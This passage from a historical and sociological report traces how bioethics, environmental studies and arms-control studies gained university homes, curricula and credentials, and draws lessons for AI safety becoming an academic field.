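# What entering the university did to bioethics, environmental studies and arms control, and what it could do to AI safety

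## What it means for a field to enter the university

Bioethics, environmental studies and arms-control studies took shape as academic fields in the second half of the twentieth century, each in response to a danger: harm to patients and research subjects, damage to the natural world, and nuclear war. People outside universities, and professors working outside their official subjects, did much of the early work. Universities later gave these fields research centres, courses and some degrees. AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, is a similar but younger field, and much of its work takes place in companies and non-profit organizations. The older fields offer some evidence of what could happen if universities took up AI safety on a larger scale.

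### Home, curriculum and credential

Institutionalization is the process by which a field gains lasting posts, money, teaching and recognition inside universities. It has three parts. The home is the research centre, teaching programme or department that houses the field. The curriculum is the material that teachers teach in courses. The credential is a degree, certificate or fellowship that others accept as proof of expertise.

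Whether a field is housed in a department or a centre matters a good deal, because departments can usually appoint their own permanent faculty and centres often cannot. Jacobs (2021), in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, reserves the word "discipline" for a broadly accepted field with degree-granting departments at a large number of colleges, because "without a department, there is no hiring". Undergraduates who major in a subject give deans a reason to pay for people to teach it, and doctoral programmes train people to fill the posts. Where departments normally hire specialists in their own field, the field has what the social theorist Stephen Turner calls an internal labour market. Turner likens disciplines to cartels, and thinks interdisciplinary programmes so often fail because they have no such market to protect them.

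Jacobs accepts most of this but adds two conditions. A field has to be broad enough for most colleges to want it, and it has to keep the respect of students, deans and colleagues in other subjects. Even physics has lost its separate department at many colleges, because too few students major in it. Astronomy is old and prestigious, but only 119 American institutions offered a bachelor's degree in it in 2009, compared with 1,378 for English. A field organized around a single danger is narrow almost by definition, so on this reasoning it starts at a disadvantage.

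A field can grow without gaining its own departments or degree programmes. Demography has scholarly associations, peer-reviewed journals and international meetings, yet Jacobs found no undergraduate degrees in it, no stand-alone departments and only a handful of doctoral programmes. Demographers look for university posts in sociology, economics or public health. Translational medicine tries to turn laboratory findings into treatments. When Jacobs wrote, it had journals and societies, and a $370 million research complex was on the way at the University of Pennsylvania, but the field still had no doctoral programmes.

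Professionalization, by contrast, means winning recognized control over a kind of work, which the sociologist Andrew Abbott calls jurisdiction. The law often backs this control. Many American states, for example, require a licence to practise medicine, though anyone may practise sociology.

Policy influence can come before any of this. In 1960 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted an issue to arms control. President John F. Kennedy later called it the "Bible" on the subject, according to the Academy's *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*. The Academy has an interest in promoting its own importance, but the dates are clear enough. The large foundation grants for university arms-control centres came more than a decade after the issue.

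A field can acquire the parts of institutionalization at different times, and it may never acquire some of them. It may have courses but no posts of its own, if philosophers or physicists employed in other departments teach the courses. It may have a well-equipped centre but no degree. It may even be based outside the university, as bioethics was at first.

People who want to establish a new field still have good reasons to want university posts. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treat new fields much as other sociologists treat political movements. They propose that a movement is more likely to succeed when it has resources such as research money and jobs, and when its members have places for sustained contact with possible recruits. Universities supply both. In the introduction to *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an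 interview, Muehlhauser (2014) notes that the propositions are a starting point and do not rest on a comprehensive survey of such movements.

### The four fields

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. It arose in response to new medical powers, such as heart transplants, and to research scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Doctors had long been presumed to be the authorities on medical ethics. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, follows the historian Robert Baker in arguing that they lost that authority largely by neglecting it, since the American Medical Association left each physician to interpret its principles by conscience from 1903 into the 1970s. Theologians, philosophers and others took on that role. One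 of them, the philosopher Daniel Callahan, co-founded the Hastings Center, a research institution independent of any university, in 1969 (*An Interview with Dr. Daniel Callahan, Bioethics Pioneer*). Universities followed within a few years, with Georgetown among the first in 1971. Callahan had mixed feelings about bioethics becoming a discipline. Schütz (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity*, recounts that his 1973 essay "Bioethics as a Discipline" claimed that standing for the field while associating disciplines with "arrogance, insulation, neurosis, and narrowness", and that he later said outright that bioethics was not a discipline.

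Environmental studies arose in response to pollution, pesticides and the loss of wild land. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book on how pesticides affect living things, brought the subject to a mass public. Foresters, ecologists, sanitary engineers and conservation societies had worked on parts of the problem for decades, some of them already in universities. American colleges began setting up programmes in the second half of the 1960s, and many more followed around the first Earth Day, the nationwide demonstrations of April 1970. Programmes in environmental studies include policy, ethics and society, while those in environmental sciences centre on the natural sciences. The field also developed alongside a popular movement. Environmental advocacy grew mostly through a large network of small funders, in Muehlhauser's account, whereas early bioethics relied on a few foundations and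 federal agencies.

Arms-control studies began as a response to the danger of nuclear war. Arms control means limiting and managing weapons to make war less likely, whereas disarmament means abolishing them or cutting them deeply. *Arms Control: 1960, 1990, 2020* quotes a broader definition of arms control, which covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. Scientists, strategists and government advisers did the early work, and they had little to build on. In Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), the editor Gerald Holton wrote that no one could have assembled such a collection even a year earlier. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT laboratory director who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, described seminars in the Boston area that suffered badly from the lack of anything to read. He did not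 blame secrecy, because even the classified literature held little on the substance of the problem. Nearly all the contributors had worked closely with the American government, and several were also professors, in fields such as physics and law. The subject was therefore already on campus in one sense, but it lacked its own posts, courses and money. These came on a larger scale from 1973, when the Ford Foundation began to pay for university centres.

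AI safety covers technical work, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities and finding out how they compute their answers, and also proposals for governing the technology. Much of it takes place at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A central worry is that people could lose control over AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Researchers disagree about how much else belongs to the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the "Safety Conception", on which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation and breaches of privacy, as well as AI-assisted terrorism and loss of control. The two philosophers think that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but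 that in practice they use a narrower one, either confining the field to catastrophic risks from future systems or treating it as a branch of safety engineering.

They defend the wide definition partly on the grounds that it shows what the two bodies of work have in common and makes people judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits. But a field that covers every harm from a general-purpose technology has no obvious boundary, and a donor who wants to pay for work on loss of control could endow a centre for "AI safety" and get something else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries have larger effects once journals, funders and departments build on them, so the choice of definition matters more when universities are involved. If Jacobs is right that colleges adopt broad fields, the wide definition would also be easier to turn into a department. Research on bias and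 privacy already has a place in many computer science and law faculties, so AI safety in the wide sense is more established in universities than AI safety in the narrow sense.

### Agenda, independence and policy influence

A university home could change a field's agenda, its independence and its influence on policy, and these need not move together.

A field's agenda is the set of questions its researchers take up and the weight they give to each. It changes when questions disappear or move from the edge of the field to the middle, but not when researchers simply write more papers on the old questions. Callahan wanted bioethicists to ask what the new biology would mean for society, and decades later complained that a narrower, clinical kind of work had won, giving the improvement of consent forms as an example. This was clearly a change of agenda, but it is less clear that universities caused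 it, since Schütz traces its beginnings to Callahan's own 1973 essay, which told bioethicists to start with the problems that scientists and physicians believed they faced.

Independence is the freedom to choose questions and publish answers that displease the people who fund the work or whose conduct it examines. In this report, a change in independence means a change in who can end a post, withdraw funding or withhold a result. Moving to a university does not by itself guarantee independence. A professor with a permanent salary, a researcher at a centre that relies on soft money (grants that someone must renew) and a researcher at a centre with an endowment (invested capital whose yearly income pays for the work indefinitely) are all in different positions. Funding also influences which questions researchers study, even when no one gives an order. In a 1969 essay that Jacobs quotes, the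 sociologist Raymond Mack wrote, "Research emphases in social science tend to go where the money is".

Policy influence means that a law, an official rule or a government decision took the form it did partly because of the field's people or ideas. Taking part in a hearing is not enough. The best evidence identifies the people and the decision and shows how one led to the other. For example, the Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reports that Harvard's Center for International Affairs prodded two officials, who persuaded the American negotiator at Geneva to propose the "hot line", a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and the Soviet side accepted. Other influence is more diffuse. Emanuel Adler argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs and standards of evidence, played a key role in creating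 the international understanding of nuclear arms control. Such influence may matter more than any single proposal, but it is much harder to trace to a particular centre or grant.

### Cause and selection

A field may change after it enters the university without changing for that reason. No one has seen what bioethics, arms control or environmental studies would have become without universities, and too much else was happening to isolate the universities' effect. Transplants, scandals and court cases created a demand for bioethicists whether or not they held professorships. The Cold War intensified, eased and ended. Congress passed environmental laws that created work for people with environmental training. Muehlhauser found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth came from deliberate field-building and how much from outside events. He wrote that the early funders of bioethics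 did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how large the effect was.

Frickel points out in the interview with Muehlhauser that new degree programmes clustered in the 1970s, when universities created women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies. Bioethics and environmental studies gained ground in the same years. Some of their founders' apparent success may therefore be due to American universities being unusually willing to start new programmes at the time.

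Comparison helps a little. Baker observes that Europe had the same disruptive medical technologies as the United States, but that European medical societies never gave up their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities. If that is right, the technology alone cannot explain the American outcome. But the comparison isolates the behaviour of the medical profession and does not show what effect universities had. The order of events helps in a more limited way, since the centres of 1973 came too late to account for anything the 1960 *Daedalus* issue did for American policy. Frickel acknowledges that single case studies by design do not produce general knowledge, and would like to see explicitly comparative research on which kinds of institution nurture new fields.

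Three cases are better evidence than one, but these three fields all survived, and they weren't chosen at random. Muehlhauser, working for a foundation that wanted to know how to build up research on AI risk, chose cases partly because they resembled that field and partly because good sources existed, and fields that fail early tend to leave fewer sources. Two of Muehlhauser's cases went badly: cryonics, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build machines atom by atom. Their advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in the neighboring fields of cryobiology and chemistry. The hostility that followed plausibly stunted both fields.

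Studying only the fields that survived will make entering the university look safer than it is, and may also distort the picture of what entry does to a field. Callahan thought that Americans accepted bioethics because it proved "a friendly force within medicine", and Schütz argues that it had to become useful to doctors to become established at all. If only accommodating fields last, the survivors will look tame both inside and outside universities, and a historian who studies only those inside could easily blame the university for it.

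## How bioethics, arms control and environmental studies gained university homes

Arms control's entry into the university is the easiest of the three to trace, because one foundation supplied much of the early money and set it aside in a single year. Bioethics and environmental studies entered more gradually, through the efforts of more people, and there is less agreement about who or what was responsible.

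### The Ford Foundation and arms control

In the 1950s and 1960s, American professors who worked on arms control mostly did so alongside their official jobs. Some moved between their universities and the RAND Corporation, a research organization that began in 1946 as an Army Air Forces project. From 1960, others spent their summer leave advising the government on security problems as members of Jason, a group made up mainly of physicists. In the early 1960s the Ford Foundation paid for a study group of professors from Harvard and MIT. These arrangements used existing experts but did little to produce new ones.

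This worried Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had attended the first Pugwash conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, in 1957. It also worried McGeorge Bundy, a former Harvard dean and national security adviser to President Kennedy, who ran the Ford Foundation from 1966 to 1979. Steven Miller, a long-time member of the Harvard centre, has pieced together its origins from documents and reminiscences. He writes that both men feared no one would be ready to replace the generation that had come out of the Second World War once it was gone. According to local lore, which Miller thinks "might even be true", they sketched a plan on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado.

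Bundy convened a panel of consultants, and in March 1973, on the basis of their report, Ford's board appropriated $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Bundy bypassed the foundation's normal procedures, and Ford offered the money, unsolicited, to a few universities it thought could lead the field. The stated purpose was to train and support experts who could give guidance on arms control and to renew the field's basic ideas. Harvard received $3 million, and Cornell received $400,000 over five years. If both grants came out of the March appropriation, about $1.1 million was left for everyone else.

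Harvard spent the money largely on people at the start of their careers. The programme supported eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year, 1973–74. By the next year it had 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four, led by Doty, and more than 400 fellows passed through over the following 25 years. According to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997*, the programme began inside the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and five years later another large Ford grant made it the first permanent research centre at the Kennedy School of Government. Graham Allison, the school's incoming dean, hoped the centre would be a "hub" for faculty members from several departments, according to the Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. The centre would also publish a quarterly journal, *International Security*, with Doty as editor-in-chief.

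The Belfer Center's *Our History* credits Doty with noticing that universities were not providing courses on arms control, which may have been true of Harvard but was not true of Stanford. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) traces its origins to campus teach-ins during the Vietnam War. At one of them John Lewis, a political scientist who studied China, met the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the law professor John Barton. They found that students knew little about war or how governments make security policy, and in 1970 they began teaching a class called "Arms Control and Disarmament". In 1973 Ford gave Stanford a grant to develop a course and write a textbook, and a year later it gave the programme five years of support for training, research and outreach. Ford contributed to an endowment in 1978, and Stanford established the centre in 1983, after it had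 finished matching the money.

Cornell's Peace Studies Program also started without Ford money. Franklin Long, a chemist who had been assistant director of the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded it in 1970. In its first research project, physicists and political scientists used open sources to study civilian casualties in the American air war in Indochina. They published their results in 1972, a year before the Ford grant.

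Later accounts differ on who received money and when. Carl Kaysen, a former MIT professor and government adviser, wrote in an obituary of Bundy that Stanford, Cornell and MIT received grants similar to Harvard's at about the same time and created new centres. Ford's annual report for 1973 instead lists the first recipients as Harvard, Cornell, MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva. Stanford is probably missing because its 1973 grant paid only for a course and a book, and its larger grant came later. Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* covers March 1976 to February 1977, so if the reports were annual, the larger grant began in March 1974, the date CISAC gives. Kaysen was mistaken about Cornell, which already had its programme and whose grant was less than a seventh the size of Harvard's.

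The sources also disagree on smaller points about Harvard. The Harvard Gazette's *Paul Doty, 91, founder of Belfer Center* (2011) gives the founding date as 1974, perhaps because the centre's staff was not in place until then. Kendall's Crimson report on the 1977 grant, *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, describes the earlier support as "smaller annual grants", which fits Miller's figure of $3 million only if Ford paid in instalments.

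These details affect how much credit Ford deserves. Professors at Stanford and Cornell were already teaching or studying the subject before Ford funded them, and at Harvard it gave money to a man who had worked on the problem for over a decade. Its grants enlarged the programmes and let them pay young people to specialize. Because Ford chose universities that it already thought strong, it is hard to tell from these grants what the same money would have done at a university without someone like Doty or Lewis. A private foundation was also not the only possible sponsor. Several European cities, including Oslo, Stockholm and Frankfurt, gained peace research institutes during the 1960s, while neither the federal government nor any American state supported anything comparable.

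### Bioethics and the missing medical authorities

Robert Baker argues that American doctors lost control of medical ethics to outsiders because the American Medical Association (AMA) left doctors to interpret its ethical principles for themselves, while European medical societies kept their authority.

In the passages that Muehlhauser quotes, Baker describes how outsiders came to fill the gap. When dialysis machines were scarce or a research scandal broke, legislators and judges wanted to know medicine's position, and organized medicine was unwilling to give one. Baker compares this with Prohibition, when the ban on alcohol created an opening for colas. The AMA's silence likewise created an opening for former theologians, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. Baker adds that the AMA was distracted from the new moral questions by its fights against Medicare and Medicaid, the government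 health insurance programmes, and against the racial integration of medicine.

Two surveys provide good evidence that the gap existed. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. As late as 1983, a survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds found that only 4.3 per cent had an ethics committee.

The European half of Baker's argument relies on two main examples. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists took no part in any major decision. In Britain, the National Health Service covertly limited dialysis and other expensive treatments to younger patients, also with little interference from bioethicists. Baker concludes that medical societies that had kept their moral authority could bargain directly with governments. The Dutch case is better evidence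 for this, because the medical association did the negotiating. Britain's single public health service could ration care quietly in a way that America's scattered hospitals and insurers could not, so the British case may owe as much to the organization of health care as to the profession's attitude to ethics.

Baker's account explains why American officials and foundations turned to outsiders, but not why so many of those outsiders ended up in universities. Several of the first organizations began outside universities. In 1965 a committee of Methodist and Presbyterian campus ministers began discussions that led to the Society for Health and Human Values in 1970. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969 as a free-standing institute. Its first money came from John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the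 Humanities, a federal agency. The founders had expected a staff of four or five at most, but the centre grew quickly. It hired researchers, ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and published the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the leading journal in the field.

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University followed in 1971, with money from the Kennedy Foundation. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its staff built a large research library and edited an encyclopedia and a bibliography of bioethics, so newcomers could find out what others had already written. They taught classes, gave public lectures and made television programmes. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who later wrote some of the field's most influential texts, recalled starting there in 1973 or 1974 after the institute's founder, Andre Hellegers, offered him an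 office. The Kennedy Foundation also paid for a small programme at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972. A year later it funded one at the University of Wisconsin, which the sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey call the first full-fledged medical-school programme in medical ethics.

Bioethics had its funders too, and Fox and Swazey think it highly likely that the field would have been "stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser puts their total funding at $10 million to $20million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and credits it with a major part in transforming medical ethics. He qualifies the estimate with "as far as I can tell", and says his impressions come from reading or skimming a few of the main histories. He guesses that without the early donors the field would have grown much more slowly, which is a weaker claim than Fox and Swazey's. Both claims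 are compatible with Baker's, since donors paid people to work on the new moral questions full-time, and the AMA's absence left those people with little competition when officials sought advice.

### Did Earth Day create environmental studies?

The earliest environmental studies programmes began before Earth Day in April 1970, so they cannot have started as the familiar story says, with colleges giving in to students who filled the campuses that day and demanded courses on the environmental crisis. The faculty of Middlebury College in Vermont approved an environmental studies major on 3 May 1965, after twice postponing the vote, according to the college's online exhibit based on the minutes. The college regards it as the first such major in the country.

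Professors led the creation of the major, although the college's own pages differ about which ones. The exhibit says that a Professor Andrews and the Educational Policy Committee developed it. An anniversary essay from Middlebury College credits a small group led by the biologist Howard Woodin, who persuaded the president to approve a major shared among biology, chemistry, geography and geology. The college's *Professor Howard E. Woodin, 1969* names Woodin and a colleague, Rowland Illick, and none of the three accounts gives students a leading part.

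Records from Washington State University, another early adopter, also indicate that faculty members rather than student activists pushed for the change. Data on 1,345 American colleges and universities between 1980 and 2010 cover the field's later spread, and statistical models of these data separate the characteristics of each college from those of its state. Environmental studies majors were most likely at liberal arts colleges and in states more inclined to adopt environmentally friendly policies, and less likely at colleges with large minority enrolments. Environmental sciences majors, by contrast, were less common where a large share of the students were women. Changes in a college's revenue did not predict whether it had one of these majors, which suggests that colleges did not add them to save money.

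This evidence misses the colleges that acted around 1970, which are the ones needed to test whether Earth Day mattered. The statistics begin in 1980, after the main wave of foundings, and the two case studies concern colleges that moved early. A college that created its major in 1965 cannot have been responding to a demonstration in 1970, so choosing early adopters makes Earth Day likely to look unimportant.

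Davey (2019), in *Teaching Paradoxes*, supplies two of these from archives and interviews. Davey accepts that Earth Day activism helped create the new programmes, but argues that older conservation teaching, college finances and the economics of outdoor recreation also did much to create them. The University of Wisconsin in Madison held a huge Earth Day, with a week of lectures and canoe protests, and a car that visitors could pay five cents to hit. But it had already created its Institute for Environmental Studies, after eight years of committee work by its professors.

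Wisconsin had taught conservation for decades, and a 1935 state law required it in public schools and teacher-training colleges. In 1958 a political scientist and an engineer at the university started a seminar on managing river basins, which grew into a graduate programme. In 1962 Reid Bryson, an ambitious meteorologist, persuaded the university's president to set up a committee on interdisciplinary studies. Bryson had served on a national panel whose members could not understand one another's specialities, and he wanted to address that problem. The committee chose the environment as its subject in 1965, partly because the public had become concerned about pollution and wilderness, and partly because the National Science Foundation had just opened an environmental sciences division that might provide grants. By February 1966 its members were imagining a new college on farmland west of the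 campus, with perhaps 10,000 students.

The College of Agriculture had a different plan. In January 1966 a task force there had proposed a School of Natural Resources inside the college, and had listed at length the departments already working on soil, water, wildlife and pests. Members of Bryson's committee supported the proposal, but most of them wanted any such school to move out of the college eventually. Twenty years later Bryson accused the dean of agriculture, Glenn Pound, of "a little sneaky back-door trick" to head off a rival. Pound wrote that Bryson had misrepresented his own committee. Both men were defending their territory, so neither is a neutral witness, but the minutes and draft letters of 1966 confirm that they were fighting over where to house the new field.

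Northland College, a small college near Lake Superior, depended on tuition and needed students. Enrolment had peaked at 750 in 1968–69, and by the spring of 1969 the administration knew it would fall to 667. The college had recently raised or borrowed $2.5 million for new buildings. Its new head of admissions, Dick Mackey, a keen hunter and fisherman, thought that advertising the remote north woods could attract students. In May 1969 he brought forty high-school guidance counsellors to the campus, flew them over the landscape in a chartered plane, and had the nature writer Sigurd Olson speak to them over dinner.

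Northland was on spring break on Earth Day. That summer, on a beach, the dean asked Bruce Goetz, a new member of the science faculty, whether he knew anything about an environmental curriculum. Goetz said he did not, but he took the job. The president, Robert Cramer, turned to the Johnson family, long-standing donors who ran a Wisconsin chemical products company. They pledged $38,000 for two new teachers and for equipment that included boats and a weather station. Davey found little sign that Northland's own students had been interested in the environment before the college changed its curriculum.

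Earth Day still mattered to Northland, because the size of the national turnout helped convince Cramer that young people would pay to study the subject. Students had not campaigned for the decision, but their expected demand influenced it.

Northland and Madison may not be representative of the rest of the country. Both are in a state with an unusually strong conservation tradition, which is partly why Davey chose it. The finding about college revenue also suggests that financial need was not a general cause, at least after 1980. But administrators at the University of Colorado in Boulder had a different financial reason. The programme there started in 1972 under the geography department, and Neff (2012) explains in *The Environmental Studies Program at CU Boulder* that the university created the major by bundling existing courses. Administrators liked this because it filled seats in those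 courses without substantial new spending. A major created this way is easy to approve, but it leaves the field with few teachers of its own.

### Hiring power

Environmental studies usually entered the university as a programme that borrowed its teachers and lacked a department's power to appoint permanent faculty. This arrangement lasted a long time at Middlebury College. *Environmental Studies Remains Strong at 47* (2012), an article in the student newspaper, The Middlebury Campus, describes a major in which each contributing subject remained almost a separate unit for the first twenty years. No one in the Class of 1988 graduated in it. The college hired its first professor specifically for environmental studies only after that, more than two decades after the faculty had approved the major, according to the newspaper's *ES Evolves Into Key Part of College's Identity*.

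In 2012 only about a third of American interdisciplinary environmental programmes had a department, school, centre or institute of their own. About a quarter belonged to a traditional department, such as biology or geosciences, and 43 per cent were spread across several units. In a survey of 334 programmes, 46 per cent of those that crossed units had no full-time faculty members, and about a fifth of all programmes had no budget. The respondents ran these programmes and had an interest in asking for more resources, but the faculty figure rests on a count rather than on their opinions.

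When a programme manages to recruit someone, an older department often controls the appointment. One professor led environmental programmes at three universities for more than twenty years and could not hire independently at any of them. Departments screened the applicants first and removed many of the interdisciplinary candidates the programmes wanted. In one case, the environmental side got a fair say only because the dean wrote a letter. When the person hired came up for tenure seven years later, the department voted no because the candidate had published too little in its core journals. The provost reversed the decision, partly because of the dean's letter.

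Calling a unit a college does not solve this problem. In the early 1990s the University of Florida created a College of Natural Resources and Environment that could admit graduate students and award degrees on equal terms with the university's other colleges. It had three staff members and no faculty of its own, and relied on volunteers from elsewhere in the university. The agricultural institute took it over in 2004. After the recession of 2008–09 it lost the authority to fund graduate students whose advisers worked in other colleges, and those advisers stopped taking part. At Wisconsin, Pound had argued that no one could build a college out of interdisciplinary programmes alone, and that a new school could grow only by taking resources from existing departments. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Florida's experience supports his argument.

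The right to hire is also of little use without money for salaries. Boulder's programme gained all the functions of a department, including the power to hire and tenure professors, but by 2012 it had seven faculty members for over 1,200 majors. Other departments taught roughly 80 per cent of its courses without consulting it, and some dealt with crowding by barring environmental studies students from popular classes. Neff says the programme generally prepared students very poorly for careers. He does see one advantage in having started from nothing, because no one had to give up a traditional course to make room for a new one.

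Research centres have a similar weakness, but it hurt arms control less. Bundy and Doty wanted people who could advise governments, and a two-year fellowship can prepare someone for that. A centre can train fellows without giving them permanent jobs if government, research institutes or ordinary departments will hire them, but it needs permanent posts to keep the subject on campus. In 2002 the MacArthur Foundation offered initial funding for faculty positions for scientists working on security policy, if the universities would pay for them afterwards. Many recipients used the money for existing posts, but Cornell created a new one, shared between its Peace Studies Program and the Department of Science and Technology Studies.

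A centre also depends on the goodwill of the university's leaders. In 1951 Yale's president objected to the policy-oriented research at its Center of International Studies. The centre moved to Princeton with help from the Rockefeller Foundation, and many of its professors went with it.

The Hastings Center is the strongest evidence that a new field does not need a university. It belonged to none but did most of what the early university centres did, including running the leading journal. It could also choose its own staff without asking a philosophy department or a medical school, while most environmental programmes still could not hire independently forty years later. Staff members and visiting fellows at the early centres, on and off campus, did much of the first full-time work in bioethics. This suggests that the main shortage at the beginning was paid time to work on the subject, which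 a foundation can fund inside or outside a university.

It is harder to say whether Hastings could have sustained the field alone. Georgetown opened only two years later and the two institutions grew side by side, so no one can separate their effects. Georgetown had 55 graduate students by 1974, and a university can award doctorates and give some graduates permanent posts. Although an independent institute can support a young philosopher's research for a few years, anyone who wanted a career teaching bioethics would still have needed a university to create the job.

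## Curricula and credentials

A field's curriculum determines what newcomers learn, and outsiders use its credentials to decide whom to believe. In bioethics the curriculum came first. By 2000 most American medical schools required their students to study some ethics, but the people who advise hospitals on ethical questions had no national certificate until 2018. Arms control and environmental studies grew without any general certificate.

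### Required teaching in medical ethics

American medical schools went from leaving ethics optional to requiring it in about a generation, though the best-known figures exaggerate the speed. None of the 94 schools in the 1972 survey required an ethics course. About a third offered an elective, 56 touched on ethics in subjects such as legal medicine and psychiatry, and 15 offered no instruction at all. Robert Baker, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, compares this with a figure for 1984, when 84 per cent of schools supposedly required a course in medical ethics or bioethics in the first two years.

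The 84 per cent figure almost certainly comes from a survey that asked a looser question. According to *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia article, a 1985 study found that 84 per cent of schools had "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years, which could mean a few lectures inside another course. In 1989, only 43 of 127 schools reported a separate required course in medical ethics. In 2000, 46 of 125 did, while 104 taught ethics as part of another required course.

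Even these counts depend on the wording of the question. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) describes another survey from 2000, in which 79 per cent of responding schools claimed to require a formal ethics course. That is hard to reconcile with 46 out of 125, unless many schools counted ethics teaching inside a larger course.

Some of the pressure came from accreditation. In 1985 the Liaison Committee on Medical Education, which accredits American medical schools, added a standard requiring them to teach "ethical, behavioral, and socioeconomic subjects pertinent to medicine". One of the committee's two sponsors was the American Medical Association, which had earlier been silent on ethics. Most schools already taught some of this material by then, so the standard probably did more to bring in the remaining schools and keep the subject in the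 curriculum than to start the change.

In Britain, a 1987 report recommended that medical schools teach ethics but gave no specific guidelines, and little changed at first. Germany made the subject compulsory from the winter of 2003–04 by amending the regulations for licensing doctors, according to *History, Theory and Ethics of Medicine*, a survey of German medical faculties. This gave students a stronger reason to study ethics than a university could, because they needed it to become doctors.

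The American requirement is nearly universal but takes up little time. By 2008 all 59 schools that supplied usable data for a national survey required some coursework in bioethics. The requirement averaged about 36 hours, or roughly one per cent of the teaching in a four-year degree, and ranged from 9 hours to 125. *Ethics Education in U.S. Allopathic Medical Schools* (Jarvis, Meltzer and colleagues, 2023) reports replies from 61 of 157 schools in early 2022, 54 of which had a compulsory introductory course. Schools that take ethics seriously may have been more likely to reply.

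The accreditors left schools to decide what to teach. In 1985 a group of doctors and philosophers, including Culver and Clouser, tried to agree on a minimum. Their paper, *Basic Curricular Goals in Medical Ethics*, said that a dean who surveyed existing courses might well conclude that no national standard had emerged. It listed seven items, mostly about what a doctor should do at the bedside, such as how to get valid consent or how to proceed when a patient refuses treatment. The group left out abortion, the fair distribution of health care and doctors' obligations to society because its members could not agree on them. Consensus statements in Britain and Australia did include the distribution of resources and the doctor's role in society, so an agreed curriculum can be broader. But a committee that includes only what every member accepts will tend to drop the most political questions.

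### A textbook for a new market

Baker argues that bioethicists established themselves in medical teaching largely because they had a book ready. Before medical schools required ethics, there was no market for textbooks on the subject, and publishers produced none. When schools began to require it, instructors needed something to assign, and they found *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by Tom Beauchamp and the religious ethicist James Childress.

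*Principles of Biomedical Ethics* gave students four principles they could remember and apply to almost any case. When a doctor discusses chemotherapy with a woman who has breast cancer, respect for autonomy requires the doctor to ask what she wants, including how she feels about her body and about living longer with more illness. Beneficence concerns the good the drugs could do, and non-maleficence the harm. Justice concerns other people, such as patients who need the same scarce treatment. The method, known as principlism, does not rank the four, so the doctor has to weigh them in each case, and two careful people can weigh them differently.

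In Baker's account, medical students and the first members of hospital ethics committees learned to talk in these terms rather than in those of the AMA's own code. Some evidence supports this. *Bioethics Education* describes the book as one of the most widely used texts in medical schools, and in 1998 the Association of American Medical Colleges made knowledge of the "theories and principles that govern ethical decision-making" a learning goal for every accredited school.

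Even with the book, courses differed from school to school. When researchers collected syllabuses in 2000, they found 39 content areas, and the average school covered 13 of them. Doctors came to share a vocabulary, which they could use on whatever topics their own school taught.

Required ethics teaching does not have to centre on principles. A 1991 study found that 15 of Canada's 16 medical schools taught and examined the subject. Almost all of them had doctors teach it, and they concentrated on particular issues, such as euthanasia, rather than on ethical theory or professional codes. This fits Baker's emphasis on who was available to teach. From the early 1970s American medical schools, led by Penn State, had hired philosophers, theologians and other humanities scholars, who naturally taught ethics as a matter of concepts and arguments.

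Some of those scholars disliked the result. The philosopher K. Danner Clouser argued against centering teaching on principles, and wanted students to study the medical, psychological and social details of cases and derive general rules from them. Casuists, who reason from one case to the next, argued that short cases invented to illustrate a principle leave out the complications that make real cases hard. Feminist critics wanted more attention to money and power. The sociologist John Evans looks beyond teaching and charges that principlism narrowed the questions people asked across the whole field.

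Clouser's side won part of the argument, since by the early 1990s teachers widely agreed that instruction should centre on cases. But teachers can use the four principles in a case discussion as easily as in a lecture, so the change in method did little to threaten the vocabulary of principles.

The first good textbook in a subject has less influence when nobody has to take the subject. Stanford's Ford-funded textbook, *International Arms Control: Issues and Agreements*, became the standard one in its field, according to CISAC. But no accreditor required anyone to study arms control, so the book reached students who had chosen the course, whereas Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* also reached medical students who might not have chosen to study ethics.

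### What students learn and what doctors do

Surveys of courses show what schools teach, but not whether their graduates treat patients better. In *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021) looked for direct tests and found 26 studies, published between 1990 and 2017, that measured students or doctors before and after ethics teaching or compared them with a group that had not received it.

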